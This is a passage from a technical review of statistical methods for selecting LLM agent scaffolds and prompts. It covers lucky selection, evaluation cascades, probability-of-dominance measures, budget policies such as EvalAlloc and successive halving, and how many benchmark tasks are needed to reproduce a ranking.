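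Lucky selection roughly accounts for the extra fall. If fifty or sixty equally good scaffolds are each run three times, and their scores vary between runs as much as those of a five-way majority vote, the best one scores about 5 points too high, which is close to the size of the extra fall. Real scaffolds differ in quality, which reduces the effect of luck, but their scores may also vary more than a majority vote's, which would increase it.

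Gideoni and colleagues got more direct evidence by rerunning the winners ten times on AIME 2024. The winners scored lower than they had when the search selected them. Because the questions were the same, neither a harder exam nor familiarity with the questions can explain the drop.

After the reruns, the probability of improvement between the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve and random sampling was 0.49, so a run of either scaffold was about as likely to beat a run of the other as to lose to it. If this estimate is based on ten runs of each, its 95% interval is about 0.23 to 0.75, and 0.75 would correspond to a lead of nearly 4 points. The experiment therefore found no advantage for ShinkaEvolve, but a modest one could have gone undetected.

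None of the scaffolds selected in the usual way did as well as a majority vote on the new exam. A year earlier, with the same model, selection exam and call limit, Lange and colleagues had reported that their best scaffold outscored majority voting. However, they reported that result on AIME 2024, the same exam they had used to select the scaffold. Three of its seven calls solve the problem with different instructions, three check those solutions, and the last combines everything into one answer.

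Lange and colleagues also reported gains on the 2023 and 2025 exams and with larger models. These gains are better evidence because the search didn't use those scores. The two groups' results may differ because they ran separate searches and one found a better scaffold. Misuse of ShinkaEvolve probably doesn't explain the difference, because Lange helped Gideoni and colleagues with their runs.

ADAS had also done much better in its original tests. Hu, Lu and Clune used it to design scaffolds for GPT-3.5 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Its scaffold scored 53.4% on 800 held-out questions, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-written design and 28.2% for a scaffold that combined several parallel answers. The selection set had only 128 questions, run once each, so selection was noisy too. But each score on the 800 questions has a standard error below 2 points,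 so luck can't explain a 14-point lead. A noisy search can evidently succeed when some candidates are much better than the rest.

*MLExpert* (2026) describes a language model trained for machine-learning engineering that designed scaffolds that could call GPT-4.1-nano up to ten times. The researchers selected scaffolds using three runs of AIME 2025, then froze each winner and ran it three times on each of the 2023, 2024 and 2026 exams. When the model had been trained only on examples, its scaffold used fewer calls than a five-way majority vote and beat the vote's score of 24.8%. After further training by reinforcement learning, the model designed a scaffold that was more accurate but used more calls.

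So careful selection isn't always necessary to beat a majority vote. With 270 executions per scaffold and the run noise measured earlier, a lead on those 90 questions would have to exceed about 3.6 points to be significant. The comparison also uses a five-way vote, but the call limit allows a ten-way vote, which is harder to beat.

### What the cascade changed

Gideoni and colleagues next combined random sampling with a cascade and compared the scaffolds using a new measure, the probability of dominance. The resulting scaffold outperformed every scaffold selected without the cascade, and its accuracy held up on AIME 2025. It performed about as well as a ten-way majority vote.

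This supports the claim that the original selection was missing good scaffolds, but it is weaker evidence that scaffold search is a good way to build better agents. A ten-way vote uses the full ten calls and takes a few lines of code, so a developer could have reached similar accuracy without paying to score fifty candidates.

### Comparing single runs

A scaffold can have a higher average score than another and still lose to it most of the time. In an example from Gideoni and colleagues, a steady scaffold always scores 20%, while an erratic one scores 12% nine times in ten and 100% otherwise. The erratic scaffold has the higher average, at 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 100 = 20.8%, but the steady one scores higher 90% of the time.

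The probability of improvement counts those wins. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed it for comparing game-playing programs, where they averaged it over many games. For scaffolds A and B with N runs each, Gideoni and colleagues match the runs in N pairs. If A scores higher in W of the pairs and T pairs are ties, their formula comes to

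$$P(A>B)=\frac{W+\tfrac12 T}{N}$$

In the example, the steady scaffold's probability of improvement over the erratic one is 0.9.

This formula compares A's first run with B's first run, the second with the second, and so on, but the order of independent runs is arbitrary. Suppose A answers 9, 10 and 12 questions correctly in three runs, and B answers 9, 11 and 10. The formula gives 0.50, but it would give 0.67 if B's last two runs had happened in the opposite order. Comparing every run of A with every run of B gives 0.56 in either case and uses the data more fully. For this comparison, W and T count wins and ties among all N² pairs, and N² replaces N in the formula.

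Gideoni and colleagues probably did the calculation this way. Ten matched pairs can only produce multiples of 0.05, and their reported value was 0.49.

They introduced the probability of dominance because a search has to choose among many scaffolds. It's the chance that a run of one scaffold beats a run of every other scaffold in the set. For scaffolds $A_1$ to $A_M$ with N runs each, the definition is

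$$P(A_1>A_2,\dots,A_M)=\frac{1}{N^M}\sum_{a^{(1)}\in A_1}\cdots\sum_{a^{(M)}\in A_M}S\bigl(a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(M)}\bigr)$$

where S is 1 if $a^{(1)}$ is strictly the highest score, 0 if another score is higher, and a fraction if $a^{(1)}$ ties for first place. Ten scaffolds with ten runs each have ten billion combinations of runs. In practice, a developer draws one run at random for each scaffold, notes the winner, and repeats this a few thousand times.

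The probability of dominance shrinks as the set grows, so ten equally good scaffolds each have a value of 0.10. Gideoni and colleagues warn that several top scaffolds will often have similar values. The winner's curse applies here too. The scaffold with the highest estimated dominance was probably lucky in the runs used to estimate it, so an independent rerun is still needed.

### An error in the tie rule

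On a 30-question exam, two equally good scaffolds tie in about 24% of single-run comparisons if their scores vary between runs as much as the five-way majority vote's.

Gideoni and colleagues explain in words that scaffolds tied for first place share the credit equally. Their printed formula gives a tied scaffold

$$\frac{1}{\left|\{m\ge 2: a^{(m)}=a^{(1)}\}\right|}$$

which counts the rivals that match $A_1$ but leaves out $A_1$ itself. In a two-way tie that count is 1, so both scaffolds get full credit. In a three-way tie each gets a half instead of a third. Counting from m = 1 fixes the formula, and with only two scaffolds the measure then equals the probability of improvement.

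The mistake can change which scaffold wins. Suppose scaffold A solves 15 of 30 questions in 40% of its runs and 3 in the others, while B and C always solve 9.

| Scaffold | Average score | Dominance, printed rule | Dominance, credit shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C | 30% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The error is probably only in the printed formula, since the explanation beside it is correct. A developer who copies the formula should still fix it.

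### When to use each measure

The corrected rule has a more serious problem in the same example. It selects A, even though A has the lowest average and loses to B in 60% of runs, because B and C perform identically and split the credit for beating A. If the search had never produced C, B would have a dominance of 0.6 and would win.

Agarwal and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 against a similar measure, which compared each method's average with the best method in a set. They pointed out that the ranking depends on which methods are in the set, and that the measure ignores the size of the differences. This dependence matters in a scaffold search because models often propose near-copies of the same design. A developer can avoid it by averaging each scaffold's probability of improvement over all its rivals. The average is 0.40 for A and 0.55 for both B and C.

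The probability of dominance can also favour noisy scaffolds. Suppose nine scaffolds average 30% with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, and a tenth averages 28% with a standard deviation of 6. If the scores are normally distributed, the tenth has a probability of dominance of about 0.15, compared with 0.09 for each of the others. Although its average is lower, its scores vary more, so it's more likely to have the unusually good run needed to beat the other nine at once.

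Gideoni and colleagues describe the use of averages as another source of noise, but in their example more testing would make the disagreement clearer. The erratic scaffold has the higher observed average in 27% of comparisons with three runs each, 65% with ten runs, and almost all with very many runs. The two measures capture different things, so a developer has to decide which result matters more.

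For most uses, the average is a better measure than the probability of improvement. If a scaffold will answer thousands of separate questions, the average predicts how many it will get right, regardless of how the correct answers are grouped into runs. A scaffold that wins by one question in most runs and loses by twenty in the rest has a high probability of improvement but is a bad choice for this work.

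The probability of improvement is useful when the goal is to finish ahead regardless of the margin, as in a contest between two entries, or when scores from different tasks have no common scale, as with the Atari games that Agarwal and colleagues studied. The probability of dominance suits a single winner-take-all contest against a known set of rivals. A developer who mainly wants reliability is better off measuring it directly, for example with pass^k.

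On the AIME, it probably makes little difference whether scaffolds are compared by average score or by pairwise wins. Each run adds up 30 separate results, so its score is close to normally distributed, and the scaffold with the higher average also wins more than half of the comparisons. If scores vary between runs as much as they do for the five-way vote, a 1-point lead gives a probability of improvement of about 0.57 and a 5-point lead gives about 0.82. A scaffold's score would jump between 12% and 100% only if something made nearly all the questions succeed or fail together.

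### What the experiment can't separate

Gideoni and colleagues introduced the cascade and the probability of dominance in the same experiment. They don't report results for a cascade that chooses by average score, or for a search that applies dominance to the original three runs, so the improvement could come from the extra runs, the new measure or both. The extra runs seem the more likely cause, because the two measures should agree closely on this exam.

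The cascade also needs more executions than the search it improves on. Rerunning the top ten of fifty scaffolds ten times each would add 3,000 executions to the original 4,500. The same 3,000 could instead score 33 more randomly sampled scaffolds three times each. The larger search would probably make the winner's curse slightly worse, but only a direct comparison could show whether reruns are the better use of the budget.

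Random sampling doesn't learn from its scores, so the cascade could only improve the final choice. The result doesn't show whether cleaner scores would have helped ADAS or ShinkaEvolve choose better scaffolds to build on. Either might also have matched or beaten random sampling if it had used the same cascade.

All the results come from one small model and one kind of question. The two exams have only 30 questions each, so even perfect measurements would leave a lot of uncertainty about other competition problems. Majority voting is also unusually easy on the AIME, because every answer is a whole number and a program can count matching answers directly. Voting is harder when a scaffold repairs software, because two correct repairs may contain different code.

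The small number of searches also limits what the experiment can show. Running one winning scaffold ten times measures that scaffold well, but a second search with the same method could return a better or worse one. Agarwal and colleagues make this point about researchers who run an algorithm N times and report the best result. That whole procedure is itself a random algorithm, so measuring it requires repeating it several times. A fair comparison of ShinkaEvolve and random sampling would therefore need several complete searches with each method.

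*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) reports repeated searches of this kind for agents that act in simulated environments. The researchers ran two more independent searches for each of three combinations of agent and search method. The edits found in each combination's three searches overlapped by more than 75%, although they were found in different orders. This is some evidence that a single search can be fairly typical of its method.

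But similar edits don't guarantee a good result. When ADAS modified a navigation agent called SmartWay, 18 of 20 edits recurred across the searches. On held-out tasks, the modified agent succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the original (95% interval for the change, −15.0 to −3.0 points). For another agent, MapGPT, all three search methods produced gains of 5 to 7 points on held-out tasks, with intervals entirely above zero. Because search can make an agent better or worse, a developer should keep the original scaffold as a finalist and rerun it with the others.

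Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern on ALE-Bench, which tests programs for difficult optimisation problems. Random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems they used. Evaluation on this task has little noise, and they saw no need for a cascade. Lucky selection is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the more complicated search showed no advantage on the AIME. They suggest that ShinkaEvolve may lose time on small edits or follow one line of development too closely.

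### How strict to make the stages

Gideoni and colleagues advise stricter cascades for larger searches, but they don't prescribe how many stages to use or how many questions to put in each, since the right numbers probably depend on the task. Their experiment couldn't support a more exact rule, because it doesn't compare cascades of different strictness.

*EvoAlloc* (2026) describes another search on the same exam, AIME 2024. Its system first runs each new scaffold once on 8 of the 30 questions. An allocation agent then decides whether to run the full test, which covers all 30 questions three times. Stopping early saves those 90 executions. But if a scaffold's results vary between runs as much as the five-way vote's, its score on eight questions has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the first test can identify broken scaffolds but can hardly rank good ones.

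*EvoAlloc*'s second stage doesn't check the winner independently either. The search and the final evaluation use the same 30 questions, and the full test that selects a scaffold also provides its reported score. If the savings from the first stage pay for testing more candidates, the highest score is more likely to be inflated by luck. A developer using this design would need to budget for rerunning the winner, preferably on another year's exam.

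## Experiments on where to spend the evaluation budget

The AIME cascade used more executions than the search it improved on, so Gideoni and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cascade was a good use of the money. Luo and colleagues ran the same search systems under six evaluation policies and counted the executions each policy used.

### Six evaluation policies

Their four benchmarks test how well a model combines facts from several documents (HotpotQA), checks claims against evidence (HoVer), reasons with the numbers in a passage (DROP) and follows precise instructions (IFBench). On each benchmark, they ran ShinkaEvolve and a similar system called AdaEvolve three times per policy. Every search made 80 proposals from the same starting scaffold. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the scaffolds, which called a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to answer the questions. The policies differed in how they used the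 300 selection questions.

- No evaluation: the search receives no scores and returns the last scaffold that runs.
- Successive halving: the search receives no scores, but successive halving then picks one scaffold from everything it produced.
- Random half: each scaffold answers 150 questions chosen at random.
- Cascade: each scaffold answers 60 questions, and those that meet a top-25% threshold go on to all 300.
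- Full evaluation: each scaffold answers all 300 questions.
- EvalAlloc: the policy that Luo and colleagues designed, which gives the search rough scores and saves part of the budget for the final choice.

The table gives the average held-out score over the four benchmarks. It reports executions as a share of the roughly 24,000 needed to run 80 scaffolds on all 300 questions.

| Policy | ShinkaEvolve score | Cost | AdaEvolve score | Cost |
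|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation | 50.4% | 0% | 59.1% | 0% |
| Successive halving | 67.8% | 22.0% | 64.0% | 23.1% |
| Random half | 69.1% | 42.4% | 68.9% | 49.3% |
| Cascade | 69.5% | 46.6% | 70.1% | 56.0% |
| Full evaluation | 69.7% | 84.4% | 70.9% | 99.2% |
| EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 43.8% | 72.3% | 46.4% |

Full evaluation cost less with ShinkaEvolve because that system discards scaffolds that fail to run, while AdaEvolve asks for a replacement.

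If a quarter of the scaffolds had passed the first stage, the cascade would have used about 40% of the full evaluation budget. With AdaEvolve it used 56%, which implies a pass rate of about 45% if promoted scaffolds ran only on the remaining 240 questions. The rate was probably higher because scaffolds improve during a search, so new ones often pass a threshold set by older ones. A developer with a fixed budget should allow for a pass rate above 25%.

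Selection helped even when the search received no scores. With ShinkaEvolve, successive halving raised the average of an unguided search by 17 points, closing 90% of the gap to full evaluation. Part of that gain came from avoiding broken scaffolds. On HotpotQA, the three unselected results averaged 46% with a standard deviation of 40 points, which is consistent with two scaffolds near 70% and one near zero. With AdaEvolve, selection closed only 41% of the gap, so feedback during the search mattered more.

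Luo and colleagues also tracked the quality of new scaffolds during searches on DROP and HotpotQA. Quality stayed fairly low without scores, but scores from a random subset of questions kept it close to the level under full evaluation, with most of the improvement coming early.

### Gaps between policies and between repeats

Results often varied more between repeats of the same search than between policies. On HoVer, for example, the cascade's results with AdaEvolve had a standard deviation of 10.9 points across three repeats. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the cascade beat the random half by 0.4 points with ShinkaEvolve and 1.1 points with AdaEvolve, but the standard errors were about 1.1 and 2.3 points.

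The cascade scored within a point of full evaluation overall with both search systems, and scored higher in five of the eight combinations of benchmark and search system. It therefore got similar results with about half the executions, although three repeats could easily miss a loss of two or three points. Its worst result was on DROP with AdaEvolve, where it scored 82.0% and full evaluation scored 88.4%.

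EvalAlloc's average leads over full evaluation, 1.1 and 1.3 points, are also smaller than their standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.9. Better evidence for EvalAlloc is that it had the higher mean in all eight combinations. If the two policies were equally good and the comparisons independent, one of them would lead in all eight less than 1% of the time.

Luo and colleagues tried other settings for EvalAlloc on DROP, and their defaults had the highest held-out scores. If they chose the defaults because of those scores, the comparison slightly favours EvalAlloc. The policies' ranking also changed when they used a different model to write the scaffolds or to answer the questions.

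### How EvalAlloc works

EvalAlloc replaces only the part of a search system that scores scaffolds. It works as follows.

1. It runs the first ten working scaffolds on all 300 selection questions.
2. It uses the results to estimate how well each question separates scaffolds, and fixes the best 54 as a shared core.
3. It fits a response model, which predicts whether a given scaffold will solve a given question.
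4. It runs each later scaffold on the core and on six other questions that currently look most informative. The response model fills in the other 240 results, and the search receives the combined score.
5. After the search, it applies successive halving to all the working scaffolds. The four rounds cover 30, 60, 120 and 300 questions and keep 30, 15, 8 and 1 scaffolds. It runs a scaffold only on questions that the scaffold hasn't yet answered.

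A question that every scaffold solves can't help to rank them, and neither can one that none of them solves. Let $p_i$ be the share of scaffolds that solve question i. EvalAlloc estimates $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is largest when half of them succeed, and subtracts two standard deviations to allow for having seen only a few results:

$$I_i=4\left(\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]-2\,\mathrm{SD}[p_i(1-p_i)]\right)$$

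It starts by treating every value of $p_i$ as equally likely. After ten scaffolds have attempted a question, its value is 0.73 if five solved it, 0.25 if eight did, and −0.16 if all ten did.

The response model gives scaffold c a probability of solving question i of

$$q_{ci}=\sigma(\mu+\eta_i+b_c+u_i\cdot v_c)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term μ is a general level, $\eta_i$ measures how easy the question is, and $b_c$ measures how good the scaffold is overall. The last term allows for scaffolds that are strong on some kinds of question and weak on others. EvalAlloc fixes the question terms after the first ten scaffolds and estimates only the scaffold terms for each new one.

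The model puts all the scores on one scale. Suppose a new scaffold solves 30 of its 60 questions and the model predicts that it would solve 180 of the other 240. EvalAlloc gives it a score of 210 out of 300, or 70%. Its raw average of 50% would look much worse than the scores of the first ten scaffolds, because the core leaves out the questions that nearly every scaffold solves.

The final selection has a similar problem, because scaffolds may have answered questions of different difficulty. In the second and third rounds, EvalAlloc therefore adjusts each scaffold's average:

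$$\text{score}=\bar Y_{\text{seen}}+\lambda\left(\bar q_{\text{all}}-\bar q_{\text{seen}}\right)$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{seen}}$ is the scaffold's average on the questions it has answered, and the two $\bar q$ terms are its predicted averages on all 300 questions and on the ones it has answered. EvalAlloc estimates λ from the data, so the adjustment shrinks if the predictions are poor. In the last round, the eight remaining scaffolds have answered every question, so the adjustment is zero and the winner depends only on actual results.

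If all 80 scaffolds work, the search stage takes 10 × 300 + 70 × 60 = 7,200 executions, or 30% of the number needed for full evaluation. Final selection adds about another 16%.

### Shared and informative questions

EvalAlloc's core is a paired comparison extended to a whole search. For scaffolds a and b that answer the same k questions, the variance of the difference in their average scores is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^{2}+\sigma_b^{2}-2\operatorname{Cov}(Y_a,Y_b)}{k}$$

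where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of their results on one question. If each scaffold answers its own random questions, the covariance term vanishes.

Suppose both scaffolds solve half of all questions and their results have a correlation of 0.6. On 60 shared questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5.8 points. On separate sets of 60, the standard error is 9.1 points, and each scaffold would need 150 questions to match the precision of the shared set.

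Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers because it exposes competing designs to the same random events. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of an economic simulation, proves that the benefit depends on the covariance between the paired results. This covariance should be positive for scaffolds that use the same model.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies the same idea to the random draws that two models use to choose their words. This would probably help less when comparing scaffolds, because their prompts differ and the draws would soon apply to different texts.

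Luo and colleagues tested shared questions by replaying the 24 searches that had used full evaluation. They kept the scaffolds in their original order and revealed all the results for the first ten but only 60 results for each later one. They looked at close pairs of scaffolds, whose scores on all 300 questions differed by at most 3 points. Guessing would order half of these pairs correctly. They also measured archive regret, the average gap in score between the best ten scaffolds so far and the ten that the policy ranked highest.

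| Questions for each later scaffold | Close pairs in the right order | Archive regret (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, shared | 73% | 0.43 |
| Informative, shared, no response model | 70% | 1.02 |
| Informative, different for each scaffold | 67% | 0.56 |
| Random, shared | 65% | 0.71 |
| Random, different for each scaffold | 63% | 0.78 |

Sharing random questions improved the ordering by only about 2 points, perhaps because the response model already corrects for some differences in difficulty. Sharing informative questions improved it by about 6 points. Without the response model, archive regret more than doubled, mainly because the averages for the first ten scaffolds were on a different scale from those for the later ones.

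The replay probably overstates how well 60 questions identify the better scaffold. The results on those 60 also counted toward the 300-question score used to decide which scaffold was better, and informative questions account for a large share of the differences in that score. If a scaffold solved one of the 60 by luck, that raised both its 60-question score and its 300-question score.

### Which parts of EvalAlloc mattered

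Luo and colleagues removed one part of EvalAlloc at a time and repeated the experiment with ShinkaEvolve.

| Version | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete EvalAlloc | 70.8% | 43.8% |
| No final selection | 69.1% | 27.4% |
| No response model | 69.7% | 44.2% |
| Random questions instead of informative ones | 67.9% | 43.4% |

Replacing the informative questions had the largest effect, a loss of 2.9 points, and lowered the score on all four benchmarks. The standard error of this difference is about 1.6 points, so the evidence is moderate. Informative questions also made the largest difference in the replay. Removing the response model lowered the score on two benchmarks and raised it on the other two.

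The test of final selection is better controlled because it used the same searches with and without that stage, so luck during the search couldn't favour either version. Final selection improved the average on every benchmark. In another comparison, applying successive halving only to the top 30 scaffolds gave most of the gain at lower cost. A developer with very little money could also skip final selection, since EvalAlloc without it matched the random half at about two-thirds of the cost.

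### The price of reusing scores

EvalAlloc's final selection used about 16% of the full budget, compared with 22% for the policy that ran successive halving from scratch. Reusing earlier results therefore saved very roughly 1,300 executions per search.

But reusing results also keeps the luck from earlier rounds. Suppose a scaffold solved three more of its 60 questions during the search than it usually would. If it reaches the last round, those three correct answers still count in its score out of 300 and give it a one-percentage-point advantage over an equally good rival with average luck. Luck from the choice of questions fades because all eight finalists eventually answer the same 300, but EvalAlloc never repeats an execution, so luck in individual executions remains.

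This can lead EvalAlloc to choose a slightly worse scaffold, but it doesn't inflate the results Luo and colleagues report, because they come from held-out questions.

Every policy that used scores ran each scaffold once per question at temperature zero. Each later stage added only new questions. The experiment therefore tests whether promising scaffolds should answer more questions, but it can't show whether independent reruns would improve the choice of scaffold. Reruns can still be necessary at temperature zero, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' scores varied at that setting.

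### Replays with coding agents

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses*, tested a similar staged method on harder tasks. Their method is a two-stage form of successive halving that uses the same tasks for every scaffold and keeps earlier scores. They ran 12 scaffolds derived from the same parent twice each on 160 software tasks, using GPT-5.5, then replayed the choice of scaffold with only part of the results.

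With 40% of the executions, this method picked scaffolds that averaged 65.3% on the full set of results, compared with 65.7% for the best scaffold. It beat an equal split of the budget at every level tested, from 20% to 60%. This supports dropping weak scaffolds early, but all the replays used the same executions of the same 12 scaffolds. The winner's curse probably also inflates the top score of 65.7%.

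In their live searches, about half of the tasks in each test came from the training set, and the model could use transcripts from that set to write the new scaffolds. Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting selection error. The bound has three parts, which account for run noise, the choice of validation tasks, and the difference between training and validation performance. More runs reduce only the error from run noise.

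For example, suppose scaffold A scores 4 points higher than scaffold B on validation tasks but 6 points lower on training tasks. If both kinds of task count equally, B wins by 1 point on average, and more reruns won't change that. A developer who reuses tasks from the search should therefore make the final choice on tasks the meta-agent has never seen.

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) used results from 34 finished agent runs on 48 software tasks to simulate choosing among them. Running all of them on every task cost about $5,400. Successive halving reached the paper's main target after about $354 (6.6% of the full cost), while running every agent on randomly chosen tasks took $756.

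The target was loose, however. They set several limits on how much the chosen agent could cost to run, and counted a choice as successful if a statistical test couldn't distinguish its accuracy from that of the best agent within the limit. The method met the target once 80% of its choices succeeded. With only 48 tasks, even an agent 14.6 points behind the best one could count as a success. At 25% of the full evaluation cost, successive halving chose the top-scoring agent within the limit only 60.5% of the time, although its choices scored only 1.4 points lower on average.

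These agents also used different models, so they probably differed more than the scaffolds in a typical search do. The replay also let successive halving use the cost of each task before running it, which a developer can't do with a live agent. With this information, successive halving was the cheapest method on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on the seventh. Without it, successive halving was the cheapest on four.

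Srinivasan and Menzies also found that choosing informative tasks can bias cost estimates. Tasks that fewer than 30% of the agents solved cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for tasks of medium difficulty. A developer who tested only on medium tasks would underestimate the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%. Srinivasan and Menzies recommend estimating costs from a separate random sample of tasks.

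The number of executions can also be a poor measure of cost. With ShinkaEvolve, EvalAlloc used 52% as many executions as full evaluation but 65% as many tokens. Luo and colleagues found that better scaffolds tended to use more tokens per question, and that the most informative questions used 8% to 13% more tokens than average. A policy that concentrates on strong scaffolds and informative questions may therefore reduce cost by a smaller percentage than it reduces executions.

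### Bandits and racing in prompt search

Researchers have tested more kinds of adaptive evaluation on prompts, which are usually cheaper to run than whole scaffolds. Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, present GittinsEval, which treats each combination of model, prompt and settings as one arm of a bandit problem. Each combination gets an index that is higher if its results look good, if they are still uncertain, or if it is cheap to test. GittinsEval tests the combination with the highest index on a few more questions, then updates that index.

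Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, GittinsEval favours well-tested candidates when it recommends a winner. It subtracts one standard deviation from each estimated accuracy, which makes early recommendations more stable.

In replays of stored answers, GittinsEval often chose a combination close to the best after using 1% to 2% of the full evaluation budget. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, with 122 combinations and 1,000 questions, 1% is an average of ten questions per combination. Ten questions can be enough when many candidates are clearly bad, but they can't separate scaffolds that differ by a few points.

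When every evaluation cost the same, Thompson sampling did about as well as GittinsEval's more elaborate index on GSM8K and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The stronger version of GittinsEval also started from average scores taken from the benchmark data. A developer would have to estimate those averages from a pilot or a related task.

*GAAPO* (Sécheresse, Guilbert-Ly and Villedieu de Torcy, 2025) used successive halving inside a prompt search and found that the results fluctuated widely between generations. It had only 50 validation questions on classifying hate speech and dropped 40% of the prompts after each batch of ten questions. A score on ten questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so large fluctuations are unsurprising. The experiment is better evidence against very short first stages than against successive halving.

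Testing each prompt on more questions leaves less of the budget for new prompts. With 250 executions, a developer could test ten prompts on 25 questions each, or five prompts on 50. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) proposes testing every prompt on the same questions and choosing the number of questions according to how noisy the task is. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) instead generates a pool of prompts, then fully validates only some of them, chosen at random or by a small neural network that predicts their scores.

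*CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of racing in a prompt search. It compares prompts on the same blocks of questions and drops a prompt once enough others are significantly better in a paired t-test. To drop weak prompts early, it uses a lenient significance level of 20% and doesn't correct for repeated testing.

Racing saved 44% of evaluations on average and produced good prompts sooner. But when Zehle and colleagues gave versions with and without racing the same budget of 5 million input tokens, the version without it scored slightly higher, at 89.2% against 88.8% on news classification and 75.0% against 73.7% on GSM8K. Both differences were within one standard deviation across three repeats. The saved evaluations allowed more search steps, but those steps didn't lead to a measurably better final prompt.

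## How much of a benchmark is needed to reproduce its ranking

The first stage of a cascade runs each scaffold on part of a benchmark, and the developer hopes that the ranking from this part will be close to the ranking from the whole benchmark. Some public leaderboards publish every system's result on every task, so a researcher can easily check this by hiding most of the results, ranking the systems on the rest and comparing that ranking with the complete one.

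### The minimum sufficient task budget

In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) studied how many tasks it takes to decide which of two leaderboard entries scores higher. Each entry is a complete system with its own model, scaffold and tools. Huang replayed the finished results of four benchmarks.

1. Take two systems, A and B, and ask whether A scores higher than B.
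2. Reveal the tasks in a random order, up to a fixed share of the benchmark.
3. Check that the revealed tasks cover every task group roughly in proportion to its size. In SWE-bench, each software repository is a group.
4. Resample the revealed tasks many times, and answer the question only if at least 95% of the resamples agree. Otherwise leave it undecided.
5. Compare the answer with the complete results.

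The minimum sufficient task budget is the smallest share of tasks that meets all of Huang's targets. Wrong "yes" answers, wrong "no" answers, and answers given before the revealed tasks cover every group must each stay within 5%. At most 25% of the comparisons may remain undecided.

The last target is needed because a very cautious rule makes few mistakes by leaving most comparisons undecided. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks was enough to meet the error and coverage targets, but 94% of the comparisons were still undecided.

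The table gives the budget for three versions of the question, with the number of tasks in brackets. AppWorld tests agents on operating everyday apps through code, tau-bench tests them on customer service, and SWE-bench Lite has 300 software repair tasks. The counts for SWE-bench Verified are based on the 496 tasks that a typical pair of systems had in common.

| Benchmark | Systems | A scores higher | A leads by over 5 points | A leads by over 10 points |
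|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 18 | 15% (88) | 15% (88) | 15% (88) |
| tau-bench | 4 | 25% (70) | 30% (84) | 35% (98) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 90% (447) | 90% (447) | 90% (447) |
| SWE-bench Lite | 24 | over 95% (285) | 55% (165) | 35% (105) |

AppWorld's systems are easy to tell apart, since 71% of the pairs differ by more than 10 points on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, 28% of the pairs differ by 5 points or less, which is close to the 27% still undecided after 285 tasks. A 300-task test can't reliably detect gaps this small, so most of these pairs would probably have stayed undecided even after the full benchmark.

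The rule that every repository must be covered is a more likely cause of the 90% budget for SWE-bench Verified than close scores. Huang notes that going from 75% to 90% of the tasks improved this coverage. Close scores can't explain the result because 69% of the pairs differ by more than 10 points, and a quarter of the benchmark, about 124 tasks, should be enough to decide many of those pairs. The budget also stayed at 90% for every lead Huang asked about.

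A developer who draws tasks at random from the whole benchmark could probably relax that rule. Qiu found that tasks from the same SWE-bench repository are only weakly correlated, so having one task too few from a small repository should rarely change the outcome. On SWE-bench Lite, when the requirement was lowered by one task per repository, 75% of the tasks were enough.

The budget also depends on how much agreement the rule requires. On AppWorld, the budget was 10% of the tasks when 90% of the resamples had to agree and 25% when 98% had to. With an interval similar to that of a Hoeffding race, only AppWorld had a sufficient budget, which was 75% of the tasks.

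*ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) added OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, where 15% to 25% of the tasks was again enough. Its Terminal-Bench experiment limited the running time instead of the number of tasks, and too many pairs were still undecided after 95% of the running time.

Their procedure could serve as a promotion rule in a cascade. The developer would promote the new system, reject it, run more tasks, or abstain if the budget runs out. In the replays, the procedure made each decision only once, at a budget fixed in advance. A developer who checked after every task and stopped at the first clear answer would make more mistakes, as in a race with uncorrected tests.

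### Asking for a larger lead

A developer may replace a working scaffold only if the new one is much better. On SWE-bench Lite, requiring a lead of more than 5 points reduced the budget from over 285 tasks to 165, and requiring more than 10 points reduced it to 105.

Requiring a minimum lead helps because it makes near-ties easy to decide. If A is 2 points better than B, it takes a very large test to show that A is better, but a much smaller one to show that A isn't 10 points better. The hard cases are now the pairs whose gap is close to the required lead, and SWE-bench Lite has fewer of those. There, 28% of comparisons are within 5 points of a tie, while 22% are within 5 points of a required 5-point lead, just under the 25% that Huang allows to remain undecided.

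However, a developer learns less with the smaller budget. If they find that neither of two finalists leads by 10 points, they still don't know which to keep. The method is better for comparing a new scaffold with an existing one than for choosing among ten new ones.

### Which tasks to run first

Running the cheapest tasks first saves money but can miss large differences between systems. Huang tried this on tau-bench, with a forced decision after a quarter of the tasks. Those tasks cost 11.5% as much as the full benchmark, but they always included too few from at least one of the three domains (airline, retail and telecom). The method missed four of the five comparisons in which one system truly led by more than 5 points, including both with leads above 10 points.

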